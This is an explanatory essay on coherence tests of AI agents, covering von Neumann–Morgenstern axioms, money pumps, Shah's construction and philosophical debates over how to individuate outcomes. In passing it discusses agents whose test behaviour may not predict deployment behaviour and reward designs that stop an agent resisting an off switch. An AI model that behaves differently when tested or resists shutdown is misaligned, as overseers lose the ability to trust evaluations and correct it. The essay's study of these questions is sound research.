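# Why coherence tests of AI agents need restricted outcome spaces

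## What is a coherence test, and why give one to an AI?

A coherence test checks whether an agent's choices are consistent with one set of preferences. The tester offers the agent a series of choices, then works out whether any single ranking of the outcomes could account for all its picks. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a shopper, a game-playing program or a chatbot. The idea comes from economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 stated a condition that a consumer's purchases must meet to count as consistent. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

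A coherence test compares an agent's choices only with its other choices, so passing it doesn't show that the choices are good. For example, an agent that always picks the crueller of two options would pass.

### Outcomes, preferences and utility

An *outcome* is a possible result of a choice, as described by whoever models the agent. A test's *outcome space* is its full list of outcomes. The modeller draws up this list, and one modeller may write "an apple" where another writes "an apple at noon" and "an apple at dusk".

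An agent has a *preference* when it ranks one option above another, such as bananas above apples. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Decision Theory*, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while many economists equate it with the choice itself. Work on AI mostly follows the economists. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) treats a model's preferences as stable dispositions to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

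A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice. The *context* is everything else about the occasion, such as the wording of the question or the conversation before it. A *lottery* is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as a banana three times in four and an apple otherwise. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. A *history* is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to some point. An agent that acts repeatedly has a *policy*, which is a rule that gives its action after every possible history, but a tester sees only a small part of the policy.

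A *utility function* represents an agent's choices by assigning numbers to outcomes such that the agent chooses as if it were maximising the number, or its probability-weighted average when the options are lotteries. The agent need not calculate or contain these numbers. Choices are *coherent* when some utility function over the stated outcome space can represent them.

### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which rankings of lotteries a utility function can represent. They needed four conditions, or axioms:

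- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, the agent is indifferent between B and some gamble on A and C.
- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so after the tester mixes the same chance of the same third prize into both.

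They then proved a representation theorem. An agent's ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, outcome O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, that is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If u works, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

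The encyclopedia entry uses three holiday destinations to show how to find the numbers. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. We then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4, because the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead, u(Bangkok) would have to be 4.

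The theorem is useful to a tester because it is an "if and only if" result. The economist Isaiah Andrews makes this case for AI systems in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). If an agent's choices violate even one axiom, no utility function over the listed outcomes fits them, so the tester doesn't need to guess the agent's preferences or have an answer key. Conversely, if the choices meet every condition of the relevant theorem, some utility function fits them, and no further analysis of the same data could show that the agent is incoherent.

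Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed a ranking of every possible lottery, but a tester sees only a finite number of choices. Andrews points out that continuity conditions have no content for a finite set of options, and recommends later theorems that economists designed for finite data. Completeness is also satisfied automatically if the agent has to pick something and the tester reads every pick as a preference. A forced-choice test therefore mainly tests transitivity and independence. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, nonetheless wrote questions for all four axioms, put them to several families of language models, and scored each model by the share of its decisions that complied. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored higher.

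### A failed test

An agent holds an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. Write v(apple) for what an apple is worth to the agent in pennies, and likewise for the rest. An agent with fixed values accepts a swap only if the thing it gets, less the penny, is worth at least as much to it as the thing it gives up. So the three trades imply:

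v(banana) − 1 ≥ v(apple)

v(carrot) − 1 ≥ v(banana)

v(apple) − 1 ≥ v(carrot)

Add up the left-hand sides and the right-hand sides. Each item appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

−3 ≥ 0

This is false whatever the three values are. No fixed values fit the trades, and the agent has failed.

The first two trades are consistent with each other, since values of 0 for the apple, 1 for the banana and 2 for the carrot satisfy both. The contradiction appears with the third trade, which returns the agent to where it started. It also depends on the pennies. If every swap were free, the sum would be 0 ≥ 0, and an agent that liked all three equally could keep trading in a circle without contradiction. One payment anywhere in the circle is enough to produce a contradiction. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the narrator pays a single penny,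 accepts two free swaps, and ends up with "exactly the same slice of mushroom pizza I started with". Decision theorists call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

The inequalities assume that every penny is worth the same to the agent, but the argument works without that assumption if the outcome includes the agent's money. The three trades then imply, by transitivity, that the agent ranks "an apple and three fewer pennies" at least as high as "an apple and all my pennies". This is a contradiction only if the agent wants to keep its pennies. An agent that enjoys spending could consistently make the same trades, so a tester who calls them incoherent has already assumed something about what the agent cares about.

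The algebra also makes a larger assumption, that the apple at the end is the same outcome as the apple at the start. Only then must v(apple) be the same number in the first and third lines. If the tester counts them as two outcomes, the third line becomes v(later apple) − 1 ≥ v(carrot), the contradiction disappears, and values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 fit all three trades. The agent may really want an apple more at lunchtime than at breakfast, or the tester may have invented an excuse for it. The list of trades is the same either way, and a tester who may split outcomes without limit can excuse any behaviour.

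### What a tester of AI hopes to learn

Language models do produce cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, a model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete, so no single ranking of the three people fits all three choices.

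*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) stresses that the axioms do not follow from how a language model is built; a researcher imposes them as restrictions and then checks whether the model satisfies them. Researchers have two main reasons to check.

One reason to test an AI for coherence is to predict its choices. Chawla and colleagues' list of accident victims had 50 entries, which makes 1,225 possible pairs. If a model's choices are coherent, 50 numbers, one per entry, are enough to predict which option it will choose in every pair, including pairs nobody has tried. A safety researcher could likewise use questions that are easy to ask in a laboratory to predict behavior in situations too dangerous or too rare to stage. Some theorists also expect capable AI systems to become coherent, arguing that incoherent ones would lose out to anyone who ran a money pump on them.

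Passing a coherence test shows that some utility function fits the AI's answers, but not which one, since many may fit the same finite set. Andrews says a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals, and wants coherence checks used alongside other evaluations.

The other reason is to find out whether an agent has one set of goals or a collection of motives that change with context. The answer matters a great deal for safety work. If the agent has the same goals everywhere, its good behaviour in a test is evidence about how it will behave in use. That evidence is much weaker if its active motives depend on the setting, because the test is itself a setting.

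A small maze-solving network shows what context-dependent motives can look like. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained on mazes that always had a piece of cheese somewhere in the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes forked at some square, and tried to predict which route the network would take from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so the choice was not purely random. The network was more likely to go to the cheese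 when it was close to the fork. Straight-line closeness still helped to predict the choice after the researchers had allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that the network was not only avoiding long routes.

Shard theory is the view that training normally produces many motives of this sort. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, credits the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. It describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, applies the idea to artificial networks that learn from reward, and adds that shards that bargained perfectly with one another would together behave much like a single utility maximiser.

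A coherence test may not distinguish an agent with one set of goals from an agent that is a bundle of shards. Udell's remark about bargaining is one reason for doubt, and the maze network is another. If the outcome space has only two entries, "cheese" and "corner", the network fails the test because it prefers cheese in one maze and the corner in the next. If "cheese" is split into "cheese nearby" and "cheese far off", the same network shows far fewer reversals, because a single utility function can rank nearby cheese above the corner and the corner above distant cheese.

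Testers of language models face the same decision and make it differently. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for consistency within that role, since it is unclear that answers given in different roles should agree. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's role unchanged and varies the task around the question, so that the model makes its choice while writing, say, a news article or a Reddit post. When the choices shift, the paper concludes that preferences are not a fixed property of the model. One could reply that a verdict in a newspaper and a verdict on Reddit are different outcomes, which a perfectly coherent agent may treat differently.

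Both sides of that disagreement could accept every recorded choice and all four axioms, but they would still need to settle which outcomes count as the same, over what period, and in which contexts. What must a tester fix in advance for a pass or a failure to mean anything?

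## Why does every behaviour maximise some utility function?

If the tester fixes nothing in advance, every agent passes a coherence test, because someone who has watched an agent can always write down a utility function that its behaviour maximised. There are several ways to construct such a function, and a tester who rules out one may still allow another.

### Shah's construction

The best-known recipe comes from an essay that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published in 2018. Take any policy whatever. Let h be a history and a an action, and define

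U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

At each step of a run, U gives the agent 1 if it follows the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Over ten steps, an agent that always follows the policy scores 10, while one that departs from it even once scores 9 at most. The policy therefore maximises total U. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy is, so it applies equally to the behaviour of a chess champion and that of a faulty lift.

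The recipe uses no facts about the agent's surroundings either. Following the policy earns the point at each step whatever the agent observes, so the policy maximises expected U under any beliefs about the world. But the recipe needs an outcome space detailed enough to record everything the agent has seen and done, including the action it is taking now. The function can't be defined if the only outcomes are "apple", "banana" and "carrot".

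The recipe can fail when the agent's own actions can end the run. For example, a game might last up to ten rounds, and a policy might press a stop button only in round 3. The policy then scores 3 and the game ends. An agent that doesn't press the button loses the point for round 3, but if it follows the policy in the remaining seven rounds, it finishes with 2 + 0 + 7 = 9. So the policy does not maximise U. The fix is to award no more points once the agent has deviated, which leaves the second agent with 2. In general, an agent that has followed the policy so far then gains at least one more point by continuing to follow it and none by deviating. Runs of a fixed length don't need the fix, because the policy already earns the maximum of one point per step. Shah assumed runs that never end, where the original function also works.

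The repair has a small drawback. Every continuation after a deviation has utility zero, so the repaired function fits the policy but no longer determines what the agent would do in situations its policy never reaches.

Shah cites *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training AI systems on rewards learned from human feedback, as an earlier source of the construction, and the suggestion came from one of its co-authors. The paper uses the construction to show that a reward function can in principle express any behaviour a designer wants. Let H be the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its users intend, without, for example, resisting an off switch. If H has any members, a designer can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, and the best policies for that reward will always stay inside H. The paper warns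 that this does not guarantee that such a reward function can be learned from a reasonable amount of feedback. For a tester, the same flexibility is a problem, because a reward function can express pointless behaviour just as easily.

An agent that acts at random can also maximise a utility function, but its behaviour is never the only optimal one. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide between left and right. If both moves have a utility of 1, tossing the coin is optimal, but so is always going left. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It treats a system's goal as an event that the system tries to make as likely as possible, and its beliefs as an imagined environment in which that event may occur. Every system behaves optimally for at least one combination of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial.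 A combination that makes the system's behaviour the only optimal one exists exactly when the system is deterministic. The paper assumes an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, so a tester could not escape the result by watching for longer.

### Dates and menus

Whole histories contain far more detail than the trick requires, and often a date is enough. The philosopher Adam Bales showed this in 2023 with the fruit cycle, in which an agent pays a penny for each of three swaps and ends up with the apple it started with. If the agent may value each fruit differently at each time, its trades imply:

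v(banana at time 1) − 1 ≥ v(apple at time 1)

v(carrot at time 2) − 1 ≥ v(banana at time 2)

v(apple at time 3) − 1 ≥ v(carrot at time 3)

There are now six unknowns and each appears only once, so nothing cancels when we add the lines up. Suppose each fruit is worth 2 pennies at the moment the agent acquires it and 0 at the other times. Every line then becomes 1 ≥ 0.

With these numbers, accepting every swap is the best choice even for an agent that foresees all three offers and adds up the value of its fruit over the three times. It gets 6 pennies' worth of fruit for 3 pennies, a net gain of 3. It would gain 2 by keeping the apple throughout, 1 by stopping at the banana, and 2 by stopping at the carrot. The agent could pay 3,000 pennies to go round the cycle a thousand times and still pass the coherence test.

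Adding dates to outcomes looks contrived when the agent is a language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation, perhaps with many copies answering at once. Labelling each outcome with the menu it was offered in has the same effect. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. We can label the first pick "A when the alternative is B" and the option it rejected "B when the alternative is A", and label the other two choices the same way. The three choices now involve six different outcomes, so they maximise a utility function that assigns 1 to each picked outcome and 0 to each rejected one. Menu labels let all eight possible patterns of answers fit a ranking, whereas with three plain outcomes and no ties, only six fit and the other two are cycles.

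Labelling each option with the menu it appears on turns the 50 accident victims on Chawla and colleagues' list into 2,450 outcomes, two for each pair. The utility function then only records the model's answers and can't predict its choice from a pair nobody has asked about. Even with menu labels, no utility function fits a model that strictly prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, unless the outcomes also include the date or some other difference between the two occasions.

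Adding histories, dates or menu labels to outcomes lets any behaviour maximise some utility function because no outcome then appears in more than one choice. We can therefore assign utility 1 to each outcome the agent chose and 0 to each it rejected, without conflict. If the options involve no uncertainty, an agent can fail a coherence test only when outcomes recur and the comparisons form a loop, as in the undated fruit trades.

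Using lotteries doesn't help by itself. The independence axiom concerns lotteries that share a prize, such as "a banana or a carrot, on a coin toss" and "an apple or a carrot, on a coin toss". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that if outcomes are histories, the lotteries attached to two different actions never share a prize, because every history includes the action that led to it. A carrot won by choosing the first lottery is a different outcome from a carrot won by choosing the second. Independence therefore doesn't restrict the choice between the two actions.

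### Indifference

The simplest way to make any behaviour maximise a utility function is to assign every outcome the same utility, say 5. Every lottery then has an expected utility of 5, so every option ties for best and the agent maximises expected utility whatever it picks. This works without adding or redescribing outcomes, so a tester can't rule it out by forbidding redescription.

If the tester takes a choice of A over B to show only that A is at least as good as B, a constant utility function fits every record of choices. To rule it out, the tester needs evidence that the agent was not indifferent. The agent's paying to get A is such evidence only if the agent cares about money, and an agent with constant utility doesn't. Choices alone therefore can't establish that anything matters to the agent.

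### The robot that only twitches

Some theorists who expect money pumps to push capable AI systems towards coherence also conclude that such systems will pursue goals in ways that could be dangerous. Shah replied to this conclusion with examples such as a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the option labelled "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Each maximises some utility function, but none seems to be trying to achieve anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out the reply in three steps: coherence arguments exclude no behaviour; some behaviour is not directed at a goal; so coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour.

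Shah's twitching robot is just a random number generator wired to some motors, so it doesn't want to twitch. A robot that did might guard its power supply, since a broken robot can't twitch. If Shah's robot breaks down, it stops, and the function it "maximised" is one whose value is highest when the robot breaks down at exactly that moment. Nobody could have used that function to predict the breakdown. One critic calls this kind of function the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

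Even a robot that did care about twitching might be harmless. A reader of Shah's essay proposed a utility function in which a twitch at step t is worth 1/3ᵗ, starting from t = 0. A twitch now is worth twice as much as all later twitches combined, because 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. A robot that maximised this function would never skip a twitch to protect its future ones.

So a system's behaviour can fit a utility function without the system having goals. The examples don't show that real AI systems will lack goals, or even that goals are unlikely. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and agrees that nobody would build an intelligent system that only twitches. But Shah argues that the reason to expect goals has to come from facts about how people build AI, since the theorem doesn't provide one.

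There is also reason to doubt that systems under pressure to become more coherent would end up like the twitching robot. AI Impacts imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If something pushes the creature towards consistency, it will more likely settle on a price of exactly twelve than come to value one particular sequence of trades. This is a plausible guess about how such creatures change, but it assumes that the creature already has something like preferences, which the twitching robot may not have.

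### Where the objection stops

None of this makes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms empty. Their theorem concerns an agent's preferences between all possible lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes, including lotteries that nobody will ever offer. A full set of preferences can easily break the axioms, even if every outcome on the list is a complete history of the world. Let X, Y and Z be three such histories. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a coin toss between Y and Z to a coin toss between X and Z. A utility function would have to satisfy both

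u(X) > u(Y)

½u(Y) + ½u(Z) > ½u(X) + ½u(Z)

The second line simplifies to u(Y) > u(X), which contradicts the first. Adding dates does not remove the contradiction, because a complete history already includes all its dates.

An agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its preferences between lotteries over whole histories. The agent takes one action at a time and produces a single history. Its full policy specifies what it would do in every situation, but not how it would rank two lotteries that no situation offers it. This is why both Shah and McGregor et al. can assume that the observer knows the entire policy and still fit a utility function or a goal to it.

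The objection therefore applies fully when the data are one observed run because, as AI Impacts notes, any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above every other. It applies equally to any number of runs if the modeller may redescribe outcomes after seeing the choices. It fails if the tester has fixed a list of outcomes that recur across choices, ruled out indifference between all of them, and offered choices that form a loop, such as A or B, B or C, and C or A. Fixing the list in advance is not enough by itself, because a tester who decided beforehand to count every new date as a new outcome would have a test that no agent could fail.

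A tester can easily collect comparisons that no ordinary run would contain by describing two scenarios to a language model and asking which it prefers. This doesn't remove the problem, because each answer is still an event with its own wording and its own set of options. The tester has to assume that scenario X in one question is the same outcome as scenario X in the next. That assumption will often be reasonable, but the tester can't confirm it from the answers.

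### Utility as a free variable

According to Bales, any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory if the modeller is free to choose both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. We then learn nothing about what an AI will do from being told that it will maximise expected utility. Constraining the utilities alone would not be enough, because an agent that wants only apples might still walk away from a full apple tree if it believed the tree was bare. The tester also needs to limit which beliefs the agent can be assumed to have, for instance by requiring that they roughly match its evidence.

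An arbitrary constraint would let the test rule out some behaviour, but a failure might then show only that the constraint was wrong about this agent. Bales therefore asks for constraints that plausibly hold of the AI in question, and suggests two ways to find them. If future systems develop from current techniques, studies of current systems may show what future systems' utility functions will be like. There may also be general reasons to expect fairly simple functions, for example that complicated ones take too much computation to act on. Both approaches require substantial knowledge about the AI, which removes part of the appeal of arguing from coherence, since that argument seemed to need very few assumptions about the AI.

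In the fruit trades, if each fruit must have the same value at all three times, the dates make no difference and the contradiction returns. This requirement has the same effect as counting the dated versions of each fruit as one outcome, so a debate about utility functions can turn into a debate about outcome spaces.

A weaker constraint can also be enough. Suppose that a fruit's value can change by at most d pennies between one offer and the next. Adding up the three dated inequalities and rearranging gives

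[v(banana at 1) − v(banana at 2)] + [v(carrot at 2) − v(carrot at 3)] + [v(apple at 3) − v(apple at 1)] ≥ 3

The banana and carrot brackets each cover one gap between offers, so neither can exceed d. The apple bracket covers two gaps, so it can't exceed 2d. Together they can't exceed 4d, which gives 4d ≥ 3, or d ≥ ¾. If the agent judges each swap by what the two fruits are worth to it at that moment, and its values drift by less than three-quarters of a penny between offers, no utility function fits its trades. Half a penny might be a generous limit on the drift for a program that makes all three trades within a second, but it would be far too strict for a person who skips lunch between the second and third offers.

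## Which differences between outcomes should count?

A limit on how far an agent's values drift is useful only if the tester knows roughly how fast they drift. Philosophers have looked for a more general rule for when two situations count as the same outcome, which they call a principle of *individuation*. They call splitting one outcome into several *redescription*. A good principle must allow some splitting, because some agents have sensible reasons for choices that seem circular.

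### Maurice and Herb

The best-known example is Maurice, a traveller whom the philosopher John Broome discusses in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. If the only outcomes are "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering", no utility function fits these preferences.

Maurice can explain himself. Cities bore him, so he prefers home to Rome. Mountains frighten him, so he prefers Rome to mountaineering. But he doesn't want to be a coward, and he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. Turning them down for Rome seems to him cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it. "Home" therefore covers two situations, and Maurice ranks them differently:

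home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all three of his choices.

Nenad Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but thinks it a good idea when the alternative is Renault. Splitting "Fiat" in two rescues him in the same way:

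Fiat instead of Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat instead of Volkswagen

Maurice and Herb make the same pattern of choices, so the same four numbers fit both. A rule that passes Maurice and fails Herb therefore has to use facts about the options or about the agent's reasons. Labelling every option with the menu it appears on would excuse Herb too, and every other agent.

Filipović points out that Maurice's pattern can arise whenever an agent cares about two or more features that conflict in some pairs of options but not in others.

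Broome uses the problem to attack a view that goes back to David Hume, that no single preference can be irrational, even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as a cycle. Broome argues that this moderate view is untenable. If Maurice may split outcomes however he likes, transitivity rules out no combination of preferences. If he may not, then some rule requires him to be indifferent between two situations whatever he feels about them, so a single preference between them would be irrational.

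Broome's argument also applies to people who test AI systems for coherence. They are often moderate Humeans in practice, because they hope to detect inconsistency without first deciding what the AI should want.

### Choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen gave two examples in which adding an option changes the choice between the others. In one, a guest offered a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but takes the medium one if there is also a large slice. In the other, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

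Both people violate the *contraction property*, which says that an agent that picks an option from a long menu should also pick it from any shorter menu that still contains it. Yet the guest is only being polite by never taking the largest slice, and the other person has learned something about the acquaintance. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

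Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, consider two ways to redescribe the cake. A tester might include in each outcome what remains for the other person, as in "small for me, medium for you". No outcome on the short menu then appears on the long one, so the contraction property doesn't apply and any pair of choices passes. The tester might instead describe each slice by its rank. Baccelli and Mongin say that the property holds vacuously here too, but that seems too harsh. The short menu now contains "largest" and "second-largest", and the long menu adds "smallest". The polite guest picks "second-largest" from both menus and passes, but a guest who took the second-largest of three slices and the larger of two would fail.

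If the tester describes slices by rank, the same outcomes appear on both menus, so the guest's choices can still be tested for coherence. But the tester has to assume that the guest cares about a slice's rank and not about the amount of cake.

The tea example needs a different treatment, because the longer menu changes what the person believes. Suppose tea at an ordinary home is worth 1, staying away 0, and tea at a home with cocaine −2. If the person thinks there is a probability p of cocaine in the house, accepting the invitation has an expected utility of

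(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p

The person goes if p is below 1/3. Hearing the host offer cocaine raises p to 1, so the person stays away. The utilities are the same in both choices, and the difference between the two kinds of tea would matter to the person even if the host had never mentioned cocaine. A tester can check this explanation by revealing the cocaine another way, such as through a neighbour's remark. If the person still goes to tea, the explanation is wrong.

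### Differences that justify a preference

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them, which he calls a *justifier*. Alternatively, the tester can list the two situations separately and apply a *rational requirement of indifference*, under which a rational agent must value them equally unless a justifier distinguishes them. Both versions allow the agent the same choices.

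For Broome, a fact is a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. If staying at home really is cowardly after Maurice has turned down the mountains, that makes staying at home worse, so Maurice has a justifier and passes the test. Herb wants nothing but the return on his shares, and the return on Fiat doesn't depend on what else the broker has to sell. Without a justifier, "Fiat" remains one outcome, and Herb fails the test.

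Most people would want these verdicts, but Filipović doubts that the rule can produce them without circularity. Suppose Maurice has a different reason for preferring mountaineering to staying at home: at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes the evening at home worse, and we can hardly know that without already knowing whether Maurice may reasonably prefer an evening without it. If feeling silly does count, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen shouldn't, so Broome would seem to need a list of acceptable feelings.

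Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, objects to Broome's rule even in cases where the list is clear. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but an agent prefers x, always chooses it and would pay for it. The rule requires the agent's utility function to give x and y the same value, so the agent violates expected utility theory by choosing x. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that the agent has an irrational desire and acts on it correctly.

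This objection matters for AI because a tester looking for unfamiliar goals could record one as an inconsistency. Suppose a model can save its work as file 1 or file 2, and always pays a token to use file 2. If the file number isn't a justifier, the two saved files count as the same outcome, and each payment implies v(saved file) − 1 ≥ v(saved file), which is impossible. The model therefore fails the test, although its behaviour is steady and easy to predict.

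To apply Broome's rule to an AI, the tester must know what it is rational for that AI to care about. Maurice's case relies on a shared human view that cowardice is a fault. There may be no such shared view about what makes an outcome better or worse for a language model.

### Preferences between pairs nobody could offer

James Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, hopes to keep the Humean view. According to Filipović, Dreier lets the agent split outcomes finely but requires it to have further preferences that fit the split. Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs. He has actually chosen between three of them. The others are:

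- home having turned down Rome, or mountaineering;
- Rome, or home having turned down mountaineering;
- home having turned down Rome, or home having turned down mountaineering.

Nobody could offer Maurice any of these pairs. If he chose home over mountaineering, for example, he would be turning down mountaineering, not Rome. Dreier calls preferences between such pairs *non-practical*. Maurice can still form these preferences, for instance by imagining an evening at home with no question of cowardice and comparing it with a climb.

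The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 imply that he prefers the option named first in each pair. If he says he would rather climb even when staying at home isn't cowardly, his preferences are intransitive after all. Redescribing the outcomes therefore no longer guarantees that he passes the test.

Herb can pass as well. He may well prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to both Volkswagen and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". Filipović objects that these extra preferences don't explain why Herb's cycle is rational, and that an agent with any cycle could have matching ones.

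That is a serious problem for a theory of rationality, but less of one for a tester, who may not mind if Herb passes. The split now predicts three further answers, which a merely confused agent might get wrong. Dreier's proposal also guards against a mistake that Broome's rule invites. As Baccelli and Mongin explain, a good reason for a cycle may exist without being this agent's reason, as when a guest takes the smaller slice by accident rather than out of politeness.

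The tester has to know the agent's non-practical preferences, and can learn them only by asking. Asking works for Maurice and might work for a language model, though the tester could never check the answer against a real choice between the same two outcomes. Asking can't work for a maze-solving network that only outputs moves. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it always works for people. Someone can report a fear of regretting a gamble without being able to say whether "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome.

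Adding menu labels also quickly increases the number of questions. Chawla and colleagues' list of accident victims would then give about three million pairs of outcomes, of which only 1,225 are real choices.

### Everything the agent cares about

A third answer comes from a 2020 paper by Mamou, which Filipović examines in detail. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes *maximal relevance*, meaning that the description of each outcome already includes every detail that matters to the agent. Once we have such descriptions, there is nothing left to split, and we can apply the axioms. We need a separate theory to work out the descriptions, because if one theory did both jobs, we couldn't tell a bad decision from a bad description of the problem.

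Maurice has four outcomes and passes if cowardice matters to him, but he has three and fails if only the destination does. He can't switch between the two descriptions to suit himself. Herb also has four outcomes and passes if the alternative to Fiat really matters to him, but if he cares only about the return, as he says, he has three and fails.

Filipović calls this difficulty double evaluation. The agent's interests determine both what the outcomes are and how it ranks them. Whenever "Fiat" appears at two places in Herb's ranking, he has some reason for putting it there, and that reason is enough to split "Fiat" into two outcomes. So an agent that decides for itself which differences are relevant will almost never fail a coherence test.

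Mamou's proposal is more useful to a tester who can find out what matters to the agent before seeing its choices. A tester who knew in advance that Herb cared only about returns could count his cycle as a failure. But a tester studying an AI often hopes to learn what it cares about from its choices.

A weaker requirement, which is easier to check, is that the description of the options must match what the agent believes or perceives. Johanna Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists who equate preference with choice, but she says this requirement holds even on their reading. Researchers already apply decision theory in this way to rats and pigeons. A tester could therefore refuse to split outcomes by date for a chatbot that has no way of knowing the date. The requirement doesn't rule out Herb's case, because he can see which shares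 are on offer.

### Axioms that apply only in some domains

Filipović argues that any future proposal will run into one of two problems. If the agent's own interests determine which differences count, the rule will permit too much. If something else does, the rule needs a theory of what is worth caring about, so rationality is no longer only a matter of consistency. Such a theory would also vary with the setting, since what counts as cowardly depends on the culture.

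Filipović prefers not to distinguish outcomes by what the agent turned down. Outcomes should be things that an agent can choose or exchange regardless of what the other options are, such as a trip to Rome. An outcome can still include a thing's history. A stolen hundred dollars differs from a hundred dollars given by someone, because either could be offered alongside any other options. On this view, Maurice's preferences are intransitive. Filipović accepts this and concludes that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not in others.

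Filipović suggests that Maurice could manage without transitivity by taking the first option he finds acceptable. If all three are acceptable and someone mentions Rome first, he goes to Rome and never enters the cycle. The method is good if it works well in the setting, judged by criteria such as accuracy and economy of effort. This standard comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer.

On this view, Maurice's cycle doesn't count against him, but Herb's probably does. The proposal is for agents that weigh two or more distinct features of their options. Herb says he has only one aim, and the return on a share doesn't depend on which other shares the broker mentioned.

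A tester who adopted this view would need to know where transitivity applies to an AI. That seems feasible for some tasks. If an AI's job is to maximise a fund's return, a cycle in its preferences among three shares is a fault, however the AI explains it. It is much less clear whether transitivity applies to questions about holidays or moral dilemmas, where several considerations compete. The tester also has to decide which domains transitivity applies to before running the test, because anyone who could exempt a domain after seeing a cycle could excuse every failure.

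Schwarz draws the opposite lesson, that redescription should have only trivial limits. On this view, philosophers use expected utility theory to describe how any goals, together with any beliefs, lead to action. Since an agent could have the goal of behaving exactly as it does, the theory ought to be able to fit all behaviour. Economists, by contrast, use the same terms to predict what people will buy, so they need utilities that attach to goods and stay fixed from one purchase to the next.

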